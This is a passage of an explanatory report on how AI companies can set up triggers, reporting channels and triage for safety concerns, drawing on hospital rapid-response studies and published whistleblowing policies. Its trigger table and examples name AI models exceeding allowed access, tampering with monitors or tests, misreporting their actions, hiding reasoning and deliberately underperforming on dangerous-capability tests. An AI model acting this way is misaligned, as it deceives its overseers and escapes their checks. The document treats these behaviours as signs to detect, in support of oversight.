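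Allan and colleagues reviewed the evidence for an international committee that writes resuscitation guidelines. None of three randomised trials showed a significant fall in cardiac arrests, but 39 of 56 other studies did. Their draft guidance makes only a weak recommendation that hospitals consider having a team. AHRQ's *Failure To Rescue*, a review for the US agency that studies healthcare quality, concludes that the benefit may be large but rates the strength of the evidence as low. *Study: Rapid response teams not associated with mortality reduction*, from a US association of nurse leaders (AONL, 2022), summarises research on 56 hospitals. After the hospitals started their teams, mortality was lower than expected at four and higher than expected at two.

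If calls help, hospitals where staff call more often should do better. Allan and colleagues did find larger effects in such hospitals, and the MERIT data seem to fit this pattern. Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2008), in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, looked at the share of emergency calls that staff made before an arrest or death. For every 10 per cent increase in that share, there were 2 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and about 1 fewer unexpected death per 10,000 admissions. Unplanned admissions to intensive care did not fall.

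Part of this result may be arithmetic. Suppose two hospitals each make 60 early calls, but one also has 40 calls for arrests and the other has 20. Early calls make up 60 per cent of the total in the first hospital and 75 per cent in the second, only because the second had fewer arrests. The overall evidence still makes it more likely than not that frequent early calls prevent some arrests, but it is weaker than the popularity of these teams suggests.

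### How often staff fail to call

*Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* (Sundararajan, Flabouris and Thompson, 2016) defines failure to call as never calling the team for a patient who meets the criteria, or calling it late. This can happen because staff don't detect the sign, don't record it, or don't act on it. In most of the studies Difonzo reviewed that looked at breathing rate, staff recorded it only 14 to 17 per cent of the time, so the fast-breathing criterion can't have prompted many calls.

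Published failure rates range from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths, largely because researchers use different denominators. In Brazil, Boniatti, Azzolini and colleagues (2013) counted late calls among patients whom the team eventually saw (*Delayed Medical Emergency Team Calls and Associated Outcomes*). Barbosa and colleagues did something similar in Portugal, using 285 of the hospital's 478 calls after excluding incomplete records, outpatients and very recent arrivals. Petersen and colleagues report an analysis from their own Danish hospital that started from serious adverse events, such as cardiac arrests, and checked whether staff had followed every step of the protocol beforehand. Staff had done so in only 12 of 144 cases.

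| Study | What counted as a failure | Out of | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boniatti and colleagues, Brazil | The team came, but staff called late | 1,148 patients the team saw | 246 (21.4%) |
| Barbosa and colleagues, Portugal | Staff called more than 15 minutes after a criterion was met | 285 sampled calls | 63 (22.1%) |
| MERIT study investigators, Australia | Staff did not call | Patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care | 70% |
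| Petersen and colleagues, Denmark | Staff missed any step of the protocol | 144 serious adverse events | 132 (92%) |

The studies in the first two rows leave out every patient for whom nobody called. Suppose 100 patients meet the criteria, and staff call promptly for 60, late for 20 and never for the other 20. A study of only the 80 calls would find that 25 per cent were late, but staff called late or not at all for 40 per cent of the patients. The Danish figure, by contrast, overstates the failure rate, because it covers only patients who came to harm and counts even a late set of measurements as a failure. An AI company that studies only the cases in its channel will, like the first two studies, miss the cases that nobody raised.

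Late calls tend to go with worse outcomes. Difonzo reports that in the Brazilian study, 61.8 per cent of patients with a late call died within 30 days, compared with 41.9 per cent of the others. In Portugal the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Delay probably harms some patients, but Sundararajan and colleagues caution that nobody knows how many of these deaths reflect unfinished decisions about care at the end of life. Staff may hesitate to call a team to someone who is already dying.

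Better monitoring doesn't necessarily help. In one study that Difonzo describes, wards with automated monitors had more complete records than ordinary wards (96 per cent against 74) but also more failures to call (81 per cent against 53). The monitors recorded more danger signs but didn't make anyone respond. A company that builds a dashboard of AI warnings without assigning anyone to act on them should expect similar failures.

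### Why staff don't call

In *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate as per the early warning*, O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021) combined 18 interview and observation studies from seven countries, with 599 participants in total. The studies show which barriers to escalation exist but can't show how common each one is, because a barrier reported in eight studies might have affected very few people in each.

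Hierarchy came up in eight of the 18. Ward doctors felt that the patient was their responsibility and that a nurse who called the team had gone over their head. One nurse at a US hospital remembered doctors yelling at nurses for calling it when the team was new, though they had since become more receptive. A formal right to call without permission has little effect if nurses ask for permission anyway. In a Canadian survey that Difonzo cites, 75.9 per cent of nurses would contact the responsible doctor before calling the team, and 15.4 per cent feared criticism. When some Danish nurses suggested calling the team, a doctor told them no.

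The team's own behaviour was an equally widespread barrier. Staff in eight studies described a hostile response or none at all. Team members asked whether the call had been necessary, or talked about how busy they were. One participant said a nurse who gets that treatment doesn't "want to call again". Most of the Danish nurses had found an encounter with the team frustrating, intimidating or distressing, and many no longer called on their own initiative. They still valued the team's expertise and wished they could discuss a patient with it before anything was urgent.

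Fear of a reprimand or of looking stupid appeared in seven studies. Some people didn't call because they lacked confidence, as happens in other workplaces, while others were overconfident. In an Australian study in Difonzo's review, about half of the missed calls were due to staff believing they had the situation under control. Written triggers ought to help with both problems, because they leave less of the decision to the individual. However, O'Neill and colleagues found that some hospitals had no clear policy, and that staff at others didn't know what the policy was.

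A trigger can also be so sensitive that people stop acting on it. The Danish protocol requires nurses to tell a doctor about any patient who scores 3 or more, but the nurses in one interview said they never did, except when the patient arrived. Nurses on the medical ward had adopted their own threshold of 7 to 9. Almost a third of patients score from 3 to 6, and only 0.41 per cent of them die within 48 hours. Not calling a doctor is therefore sensible for any single patient in this range, but there are so many of these patients that they account for almost 40 per cent of deaths in the first two days.

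Jacob, Moriarty and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising paediatric afferent component early warning systems*, propose a model for children's hospitals that includes formally recognising staff concern as a valid sign, adopting a "no false alarms" policy so that nobody gets into trouble for an unnecessary call, and reviewing calls to learn from them. They derived the model mostly from theory and from studies of what goes wrong, so the design is reasonable but still needs testing.

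### Letting patients and families call

Jacob and colleagues also want hospitals to support families in raising concerns, because a parent may notice a change in a child before any measurement shows it. England's National Health Service has made this a formal right, called Martha's Rule, which lets patients, families and staff ask for an urgent review by a different team. The rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after her parents raised concerns about her care.

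Hospitals can judge a rapid-response scheme by how many calls people make and what share of those calls change the treatment. That share should be well below 100 per cent. If nearly every call changed something, people would probably be waiting until they were certain before calling. An AI company could let people outside the responsible team use its channel, including contractors and staff who only use the model, because they may notice odd behaviour that the developers have got used to.

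### A trigger list for AI work

Any single sign on an AI trigger list should be enough to raise a question, because nobody has the data to weight signs such as a missing filter or a strange answer in a combined score. People should be able to observe each sign without knowing its cause. The list below is a starting point that a company would need to adapt to its own systems.

| Trigger | Raise it when |
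|---|---|
| Silent safeguard | A required filter, monitor or log is off, or has recorded nothing for three days in a row |
| Out of bounds | A model used a network, account, file or tool that its task did not allow |
| Tampering | A model changed or got around its monitoring or test settings, or described its actions in a way that the logs contradict |
| Forbidden help | A model gave an answer that company policy requires it to refuse |
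| Skipped check | A model went into use without a required safety test, or after failing one |
| Worried | Anyone thinks something may be unsafe, even if they can't explain why |

The three-day limit shows how a company might choose a threshold. Suppose a working filter blocks at least one request on 80 per cent of days, and that each day is independent of the last. If one day without a block triggered a case, this filter would cause about 50 false alarms over 250 working days. At the example company, which already handles 200 cases a year, those alarms would use up the specialist's spare time. Three days in a row without a block would happen by chance only once or twice a year. Before adopting any trigger, a company can run it against old logs and count how often it would have fired. MERIT's critics wanted a similar count of patients who met the criteria but came to no harm, which nobody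 had.

With no blocked requests for eleven days, the engineer's blank log clearly meets the first trigger. Someone checking on the third day would have raised it about a week earlier. The engineer doesn't have to decide whether the filter is broken or ask the assistant's owners for permission. If a colleague says that somebody probably approved an exemption, the engineer should still raise it unless the colleague can produce the approval. Without that approval, the colleague is acting like the Danish doctors who told nurses not to call.

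Suppose a contractor is testing a new model before release. The model explains chemistry fluently in ordinary conversation but makes elementary mistakes in formal tests of dangerous knowledge. The contractor suspects that the model is doing badly on purpose, which would make it look safer than it is. None of the first five triggers applies, because the model hasn't broken out of anything, given a forbidden answer or contradicted a log. The contractor can still raise the case under the last line of the table, "worried", attach a few pairs of answers and let a specialist find out whether the difference is real. Without that line, the contractor would probably wait for better evidence, and the company might release the model in the meantime.

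To avoid the hospital teams' mistakes, whoever receives these cases should thank the person who raised the concern and never ask why they bothered them. People will stop using a list on the intranet if they get many replies like the ones the Danish nurses described. The recipient should also record that the person raised the concern. Junior nursing staff in Singapore wanted such a record so that nobody could later blame them for keeping quiet.

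### Where the hospital comparison fails

Hospitals can study their triggers because patients deteriorate often. Even so, MERIT analysed 11,242 serious adverse events and didn't settle whether the teams worked. The example company has only five serious cases a year, so outcomes alone might not show, even after decades, whether three blank days is a better threshold than five.

Doctors broadly agree on normal ranges for vital signs, while AI companies are still working out what normal behaviour looks like for each new model. A model may also hide its reasoning, as insiders at AI companies have reported, whereas a patient's pulse doesn't change to avoid a doctor's attention. The absence of a listed sign is therefore weaker reassurance about a model than about a patient.

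The biggest difference comes after the call. A hospital team can usually tell within minutes whether a patient is in danger, and the next few days show whether it was right. A specialist can confirm a missing filter just as quickly, but might study the contractor's chemistry answers for a month and still disagree with a colleague about what they mean. A company can therefore copy hospitals' open right to call and written signs fairly directly, but "worried" cases will need someone with the authority to decide what to do while the experts still disagree.

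## Ways in: informal questions, formal reports and anonymous lines

A nurse who sees a listed sign has one number to dial, but the engineer with the blank log could post in a team chat, email a compliance office or fill in an anonymous web form. The choice affects how soon someone can answer and who learns the engineer's name. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that explain these options in some detail, while their main competitors publish much less.

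### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's (2026) Raising Concerns Policy, issued in January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct, which means breaking the law or company policy or creating a health and safety risk at work, from "AI Safety Concerns". An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society, for example a worry about a gap in pre-launch testing.

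OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of work, because judging them takes a lot of background knowledge. Staff can go at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that Compliance manages, if they are unsure how to raise a concern at work, feel uncomfortable, or think the matter needs more attention. The line has been open around the clock since April 2024, according to the announcement OpenAI (2026) published alongside the policy.

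Once a report reaches Compliance, the company's promises depend on which kind it is.

| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No time given |
| Handling | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | Compliance reviews it with subject experts, and OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation |
| Question to settle | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
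| Progress update | Within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances | None promised |
| End | Notice that the issue is resolved | Notice that the review is over |
| Later check on the raiser | Possible contact 30 to 45 days after closing, for certain cases such as harassment or retaliation | None promised |

OpenAI could reasonably decline to promise a quick verdict on safety concerns, because the contractor's suspicion that a model is failing chemistry tests on purpose could take a month to examine. But acknowledging a report takes no expertise, so OpenAI could promise to acknowledge both kinds of report within two days.

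It is also hard for the person raising a concern to tell which of the two kinds it is. OpenAI treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, as an example of a safety concern. Suppose the blank log were at OpenAI. If somebody had deliberately switched the filter off against policy, the engineer would be promised a two-day acknowledgement and a 30-day update. If the filter had failed by accident, the engineer would be promised neither, although the assistant would be just as dangerous. The engineer can't tell from the log which of these happened. A company should therefore make the same basic promises to everyone who raises a concern and decide afterwards what kind of case it has.

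OpenAI's safety review mainly checks that a concern has reached the right people. Compliance can pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board, or conclude that the appropriate people have already made the decision. This helps keep concerns from getting lost, but it doesn't necessarily give the person who raised one a second opinion on whether the decision was right.

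### Anthropic's informal route

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covered only suspected failures to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Separate, unpublished policies dealt with other kinds of misconduct. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer.

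In February 2026, Anthropic added informal outreach, a simple email route and a choice of recipient. An informal conversation does not trigger an investigation unless the person then files a report.

That rule should help people who doubt their worry counts or don't want to get a colleague into trouble. The engineer could describe the blank log to someone who understands filters, without starting a process against the team that runs the assistant. But if the listener says it's probably fine and the engineer drops it, the company has no record of the question and nobody has looked at the filter.

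A company that copies this route should let the listener act on a hazard but let the person who raised it decide whether to accuse anyone. Checking a filter's settings doesn't require investigating a person, so the listener should have them checked the same day. The listener should also write down the question and the answer, leaving out the engineer's name if the engineer prefers.

Anthropic also describes three staff channels on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices that it updated in July 2026. Staff can use an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for sharing concerns and suggesting improvements, or the anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The blank log could belong in any of them. The engineer shouldn't have to work out which, so whoever receives a case in the wrong channel should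 move it rather than ask the engineer to start again.

### What Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish

Under Google's published code of conduct, staff can go to a manager, human resources, an ethics office or the Alphabet Helpline, which is run for Google's parent company and takes both questions and reports of suspected violations. Staff can also report misconduct by the chief executive or other top executives to the audit committee of Alphabet's board, but the code gives only a postal address for it. The code's reporting section lists no separate route for AI safety. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers severe risks from its most capable models, mentions "escalation procedures" in its governance section but does not explain how an employee would start one.

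Meta's code of conduct cites a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders can't access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies. Meta does link to an integrity line. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) encourages employees to report concerns about AI governance through the company's existing channels, which include an anonymous option, and promises protection from retaliation.

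The framework xAI (2026) issued in June lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of a serious incident, but describes no procedure for it. xAI may still have one. It told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had someone to oversee whistleblowing, as well as confidentiality and protection from retaliation. Outsiders, including people deciding whether to work there, can't check the details.

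Transformer asked Meta and Alphabet in late 2025 whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies, and neither replied. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told the outlet that an AI company he didn't name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish these policies.

A decent policy may do little good if staff have seen the company take action against a critic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy "reasonable" but says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical book about Meta. According to the institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), a politician said that she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily.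 Publishing a book is very different from asking a question at work, but employees who want to know how Meta treats dissent can look at her case, while few facts have been published about raising concerns internally.

### Finding the way in

Publishing a policy lets staff read it at home without anyone noticing. A former insider at one AI company reported in AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page calling on companies to publish their policies, that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, someone with a complaint about a manager would have had good reason to skip the training.

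An Anthropic employee's public account shows that finding a reporting channel can take some searching, even for someone who isn't worried. Before the company published its reporting policy, the employee described how they would report a failure to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy. They remembered that an anonymous route existed and guessed that it had a shortcut, a keyword that opens an internal page, but they couldn't remember the keyword. After thinking of "reports" and "violations", they searched the shortcuts beginning with "rsp-" and found "rsp-noncompliance". It opened a two-page policy with a link to the outside reporting site. The employee stopped at the site's empty text box to avoid filing a nuisance report.

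The employee later added a few alternative keywords, a good fix that probably took a minute. But they already knew that the route existed and what the abbreviation stood for. The shortcut is named after the policy it enforces, while most people will be thinking about what they saw. The engineer with the blank log is more likely to type "filter off" or "unsafe", and might not suspect that a missing filter has anything to do with a scaling policy.

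The reporting site itself was easier to reach. Its link worked outside the company network, so people could report from their own devices or after leaving the company.

At the time of the account, a person who didn't trust the Responsible Scaling Officer could send a report to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Someone discussing the account wanted the contact to be a board member other than these two, and the employee agreed to suggest it. A simple remedy is to offer a choice of recipients, at least one of whom doesn't answer to the person under suspicion.

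### How anonymous messaging works

On a two-way anonymous line, the raiser fills in a web form without giving a name and receives a password. The company's reviewer posts questions on the same site, and the raiser logs back in to answer them. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that might reveal who filed a report. It also says that it sends any meeting request through the line and that the raiser may refuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave four of the eight companies full marks for this feature.

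A conversation through an anonymous line works only if the person who made the report checks back. Alphabet warns people who use its Helpline anonymously that it can't contact them and that they will need to check in again. Someone who files a report and doesn't return could miss a question whose answer would have settled the case.

Delays between messages cause the most trouble in technical cases. Suppose a specialist has four questions about the contractor's chemistry results, each depending on the answer to the last, and the contractor logs in every three days. The exchange could take 12 days, while a phone call might take 15 minutes. The specialist can shorten it by asking everything at once and giving the contractor a date to return. The site could also send alerts to a throwaway email address. Even with these measures, the exchange would work much less well than sitting down together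 to look at the model's answers on a screen.

Anonymity fails when the contents of a report identify its author. If six people opened the filter log that week, anybody with the access records can narrow the list to those six, and if only the engineer opened it, they can work out the name, however well the reporting site hides it. The Anthropic employee acknowledged this problem and thought the company could do little about it beyond a strong promise not to retaliate.

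A company can sometimes do more to protect a reporter's identity by separating the check from the report. One person at intake keeps the original text and asks for the filter settings of every internal tool, preferably as part of a regular monthly sweep. The assistant's owners then learn only that someone is checking filters, as they already knew. This works for checking a setting, but not for resolving a dispute about what a manager told three people in a meeting.

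For most technical concerns, confidential reporting is probably a better compromise than anonymity. One person knows who raised the concern, can phone them, and agrees not to share their name without permission. Follow-up questions can be answered quickly, but whoever raises the concern has to trust that person. An anonymous line should still be available for people who trust nobody at the company, and they should be told before they file that it will be slower and that the details in their report may identify them.

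### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts and sent the company its findings. OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision. The revised policy is 13 pages long, up from three. AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), called it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier AI company. AIWI counted eight of its 13 recommendations as at least partly addressed, including three of the five it considered critical.

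One of those three concerned the legal team, which had a large part in handling reports under the old policy even though its first duty was to protect the company. Compliance now coordinates reports. AIWI also welcomed the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new time limits. However, the time limits appear only under misconduct, which AIWI did not mention, so they help someone reporting an unsafe model less than its praise suggests.

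AIWI still found it unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and the executives. This matters much more if an executive ordered a filter off than if the filter failed by accident, because the person reporting it needs to know whether that executive has any power over the people reviewing the report.

Enforceability was another gap. OpenAI strictly prohibits retaliation, but AIWI found no binding language that would give employees rights beyond those already in law. US technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning they can dismiss someone without giving a reason, and employment contracts often preserve that freedom regardless of company policy. OpenAI also has not ruled out using attorney-client privilege to keep its discussions of a report out of a later lawsuit, even though those discussions might be the best evidence of why a manager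 dismissed someone.

AIWI found no way to appeal an outcome under OpenAI's policy. It also found that the requirement to get a person's consent before revealing their identity appears only in the European Union appendix, and that the policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates required by California's SB 53. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down, but an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on the written promises.

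### Talking to the team or to a lawyer

Open discussion helps with ordinary safety questions because the person who knows about an exemption may be reading the thread, and anyone else with the same doubt sees the answer. The Anthropic employee said they would post in a suitable chat channel, usually a public one, and that colleagues occasionally did this when they wanted to check something. They also trusted the company to welcome more serious reports, though not everyone will share that trust.

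Internal reports can help the company too. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. More reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The study doesn't show that the reports caused the difference, since firms that encourage reporting may be better run in other ways. Lower fines also don't help an employee who loses their job.

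The National Whistleblower Center, which is led by a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if the company's lawyers handle the reports. Those lawyers must act in the company's interest and don't have to tell the government what they learn. AIWI points to the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*, which held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank financial reform law don't protect someone who reports internally but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill written for AI staff, had not become law when AIWI published its assessment.

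OpenAI and the lawyers have different people in mind. The lawyers' advice makes little sense for a routine question like the engineer's. But an employee with documents showing that an executive hid a failed safety test may end up in court against the company, and should get independent advice before telling anyone there. They also need to know which documents they can safely share, because OpenAI still forbids staff from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

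Cases are difficult when a question turns into an accusation. Suppose an engineer asks why a filter is off, and a manager replies that it's off to meet a deadline and tells the engineer to drop the subject. The engineer may now have something to report, but has already asked about it under their own name. A company can reduce the risk to the engineer by protecting people who ask questions as fully as those who file reports, and by stating on the intake page that anyone may consult a lawyer or an outside authority at any point. OpenAI already tells its staff that they can report to outside authorities without informing the company first.

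### Do nine in ten retaliation cases show that internal reporting is dangerous?

AIWI supports its warning with research by Stephen Kohn and colleagues, in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI's earlier article on Anthropic put the share at 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC. Judging the risk of internal reporting from these figures also requires knowing what share of all whistleblowers report internally. If 95 per cent do, they will make up 95 per cent of retaliation cases even when internal and external reporting are equally dangerous.

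According to AIWI, 75 per cent of successful SEC cases in 2021 came from people who had first reported internally. The table below uses a hypothetical group of 1,000 whistleblowers, 100 of whom suffer retaliation, and assumes that 95 of those 100 had reported internally.

| Share who report internally | Retaliation among internal reporters | Retaliation among those who only go outside |
|---|---|---|
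| 75% | 95 of 750 (13%) | 5 of 250 (2%) |
| 90% | 95 of 900 (11%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| 95% | 95 of 950 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| 99% | 95 of 990 (10%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

Using AIWI's figure of 75 per cent for the share of people who report internally, and counting 95 of the 100 retaliation cases as internal, we get a risk of retaliation about six times as high for reporting internally as for going straight outside. If only 90 of the cases were internal, the risk would be three times as high. If 99 per cent of people reported internally, going straight outside would look far more dangerous.

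The right row is probably well below the first. The 75 per cent figure covers only people who went to the SEC and won an award. It leaves out everyone who raised a problem at work and never contacted a regulator, which is surely most people with a concern about their job. A confidential report to a regulator might still be safer, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. So the lawyers may well be right about serious allegations, but the 90 per cent figure doesn't establish it. That figure is even weaker evidence about routine questions, because it comes from legal cases, and few of those can have begun with someone asking whether a filter was on.

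### Preventing retaliation

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes repeatedly isolating someone or singling them out, and Alphabet's includes excluding someone from meetings with clients and other important people. Both definitions cover the subtle penalties that staff say they fear, although these are hard to prove. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition. This is reasonable because raising a concern shouldn't protect anyone from criticism of poor work, but a bad performance review is an easy way to punish someone for raising one.

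A follow-up check could catch some retaliation. OpenAI checks in 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, but its examples of cases that get a check are workplace complaints such as harassment and retaliation. Someone who reported an unsafe model might therefore hear from nobody unless they had already complained of retaliation. The check also comes too early to catch some harm to pay and promotion, which may not appear for months if those decisions are made once a year.

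For allegations, and in other cases if the raiser asks, a company could check on the raiser a month after closing the case and again after the next round of pay decisions. It could also require someone outside the raiser's chain of command to approve any dismissal, demotion or poor review during that year. The approver would need to know the raiser's name, so the raiser should agree first. Writing the promise into employment contracts would help close the enforceability gap that AIWI found. A company doesn't need to follow up 195 routine questions a year this way, and doing so would make asking seem more dangerous than it is.

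### A recommended set of entrances

One page should link to every channel for raising a concern. People should be able to reach it from the tools they already use and find it by searching for any keyword a worried person might try. Questions and reports from every channel go into the same case record, with access to allegations restricted.

| Entrance | Suitable for | Who receives it | Who knows the raiser's name |
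|---|---|---|---|
| Open question thread | Ordinary questions, such as whether a filter should be off | The specialist on duty | Everyone in the thread |
| Private message or email | Half-formed worries, and concerns that are awkward to raise in front of the team | The raiser's choice of at least two named people | The recipient, and others only if the raiser agrees |
| Anonymous two-way line | Allegations, and anyone afraid to give a name | An investigator outside the team concerned, or a board member if executives are involved | Nobody, unless the facts reveal it |
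| Emergency contact | Harm that is happening now | Someone on call who can switch a system off | Whoever needs it to stop the harm |

At the example company, which averages four cases a week, one specialist could handle both the thread and the private messages. Someone else needs to run the anonymous line, because the specialist works closely with the teams that people might report. The same page should list the relevant outside authorities and sources of independent legal advice.

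People who ask in the thread or by private message don't need a form, since whoever receives the question can fill in the record. For everyone else, a form with five fields is enough. Here is how the engineer might complete it.

| Field | The engineer's answer |
|---|---|
| What did you see, and where? | The coding assistant's log shows no blocked requests for eleven days. Link attached. |
| Is it still happening? | Yes, as of this morning. |
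| What do you think it could mean? A guess is fine. | The safety filter may be off, or the logging may be broken. |
| Is there anyone who should not see this? | No. |
| How can we reach you? Leave this blank to stay anonymous. | Name and work chat. |

Only the first field should be compulsory. The form doesn't ask for proof or a solution. It also doesn't ask how serious the matter is, since the engineer can't know until someone has looked at the filter. The fourth field lets a raiser keep an allegation from the person it accuses before anyone at intake reads it. If the last field is blank, the site should show a password and a date to log back in, with a plain warning that nobody can contact the raiser in the meantime.

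## Sorting and routing cases

The specialist has received the engineer's form along with three other cases that week, and must decide how soon each one needs attention and who should handle it. If the specialist misjudges the urgency, the report of a missing filter waits behind routine questions while hundreds of colleagues use the assistant. The specialist could also send the case to the security desk by mistake, where someone may take days to work out that it belongs elsewhere.

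### How help desks sort requests

IT help desks usually divide support into tiers. First-tier staff take every request and answer the common ones from written instructions. They pass the rest to second-tier specialists in a particular system, and the hardest problems go to a third tier, the people who built the system. Tiers keep the experts from spending time on forgotten passwords, but every hand-off takes time, and the next person often asks the same questions again.

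Help desks commonly set a problem's priority by combining its impact (how much harm it could do) with its urgency (how soon someone has to act to prevent that harm). The blank log scores high on both. The contractor's suspicion that a new model is failing chemistry tests on purpose also scores high on impact, but is less urgent if the release is six weeks away. It becomes more urgent every week, so someone has to reassess its priority.

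*DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft's Azure cloud service sorts and routes incidents. Each incident has a severity from 0, the worst, to 4. For severities 0 to 2, the system calls an engineer on duty, then a second one if the first doesn't answer. For severity 4, teams typically have two or three days. The second engineer is the part most worth copying, because a company with one specialist has nobody to sort cases when that person is ill.

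With four cases a week, the example company doesn't need three tiers. The specialist can answer the questions they know and pass the rest to the team that built the system. Each case passed on should include the raiser's own words and a note of what the specialist has already checked.

### How often cases reach the wrong team

Software developers call it "bug tossing" when a report goes from one person to another until somebody can fix it, according to *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a research review. Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann found in *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* that developers reassigned 37 to 44 per cent of bug reports at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Eclipse, a programming tool. Reassigned bugs took longer to fix.

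Large companies also have trouble getting service failures to the right team. Chen, He and colleagues (2019) studied 20 Microsoft services in *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* and found that staff reassigned between 4 and 92 per cent of incidents, depending on the service. *Continuous Incident Triage for Large-Scale Online Service Systems* (2019) covers eight services and reports a range of 5 to 68 per cent. At the worst of these services, engineers exchanged about 11 messages on average before an incident reached the right team.

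Pham and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in the time it takes to stop the harm when an incident goes to the wrong team first. Some of that increase is probably because confusing faults are harder both to route and to repair. But even a doubling would matter for a filter that someone could check in ten minutes.

Reports from people seem to be harder to route than automatic ones. At Azure, staff rerouted nearly a third of the incidents that customers reported, many of them more than twice. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found a smaller gap, with staff reassigning 14.3 per cent of the incidents that people detected and 9.3 per cent of those that monitoring software detected. One reason is that the software names the failing service in the incident's title. A company can get some of the same benefit by asking people where they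 saw the problem, as the engineer's form does.

Reassigning a case is sometimes reasonable, because the first team may have to investigate before anyone can tell whose problem it is. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) includes a rule that treats more than two changes of owner as a warning sign and counts several changes within five minutes as one. The example company could use the same limit. When a case is about to move for a third time, the specialist should bring everyone involved into one conversation and have them agree on an owner before the conversation ends.

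A company of 1,000 people should find routing much easier than Azure, which has more than 10,000 teams. But an outage usually has an owner, whereas three teams could each honestly say that the blank log belongs to another.

### Missed cases and false alarms

In emergency medicine, under-triage means treating a serious case as minor, and over-triage means treating a minor case as serious.

Suppose a paramedic at a car crash has to choose between the nearest hospital and a trauma centre, where surgeons are ready to operate. A patient with hidden internal bleeding could die at the nearest hospital while waiting for a transfer. If a patient with only bruises goes to the trauma centre, a team of surgeons and nurses loses perhaps an hour. Because the first mistake is so much worse, trauma systems set a low threshold for sending patients to trauma centres and accept that many of them won't need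 to be there. But the threshold can't be too low, because a team seeing a patient with bruises can't treat the next patient who is bleeding.

The same trade-off applies to the example company's 200 cases, five of them serious. Suppose triage catches 80 per cent of serious cases and clears 90 per cent of the others. It flags four of the five serious cases, missing one, and about 20 of the 195 lesser ones, for a total of about 24. Although the triage is fairly accurate, only about one flagged case in six is serious, because lesser cases outnumber serious ones by 39 to 1.

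The company could lower its threshold and flag anything even slightly suspicious. The second row of the table covers this option, on the assumption that it would catch 95 per cent of serious cases and clear only 70 per cent of the rest.

| Bar for flagging | Flagged per year | Serious cases among them | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, clears 90% | About 24 | 4 | 1 a year |
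| Catches 95%, clears 70% | About 63 | 4.75 on average | 1 every four years |
| Flags everything | 200 | 5 | None, but no case gets priority |

The lower bar adds 39 false alarms a year and catches three more serious cases every four years, or 52 false alarms for each extra serious case. If a first look takes an hour, each extra case takes 52 hours of the specialist's time to find, which is well worth it for a company that runs an AI model capable of helping someone grow a pathogen. It would not be worth it if each false alarm took a week or meant shutting down a tool everybody uses, so the first look has to be quick and cause little disruption.

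The consequences of missing a serious case depend on what happens to the cases that triage clears. At the example company, the specialist still examines every cleared case, so the specialist finds a missed one later, when it comes up in the ordinary queue. If the company closed cleared cases unread, nobody would find it, and the company would never learn how accurate its triage was.

### AI-assisted triage

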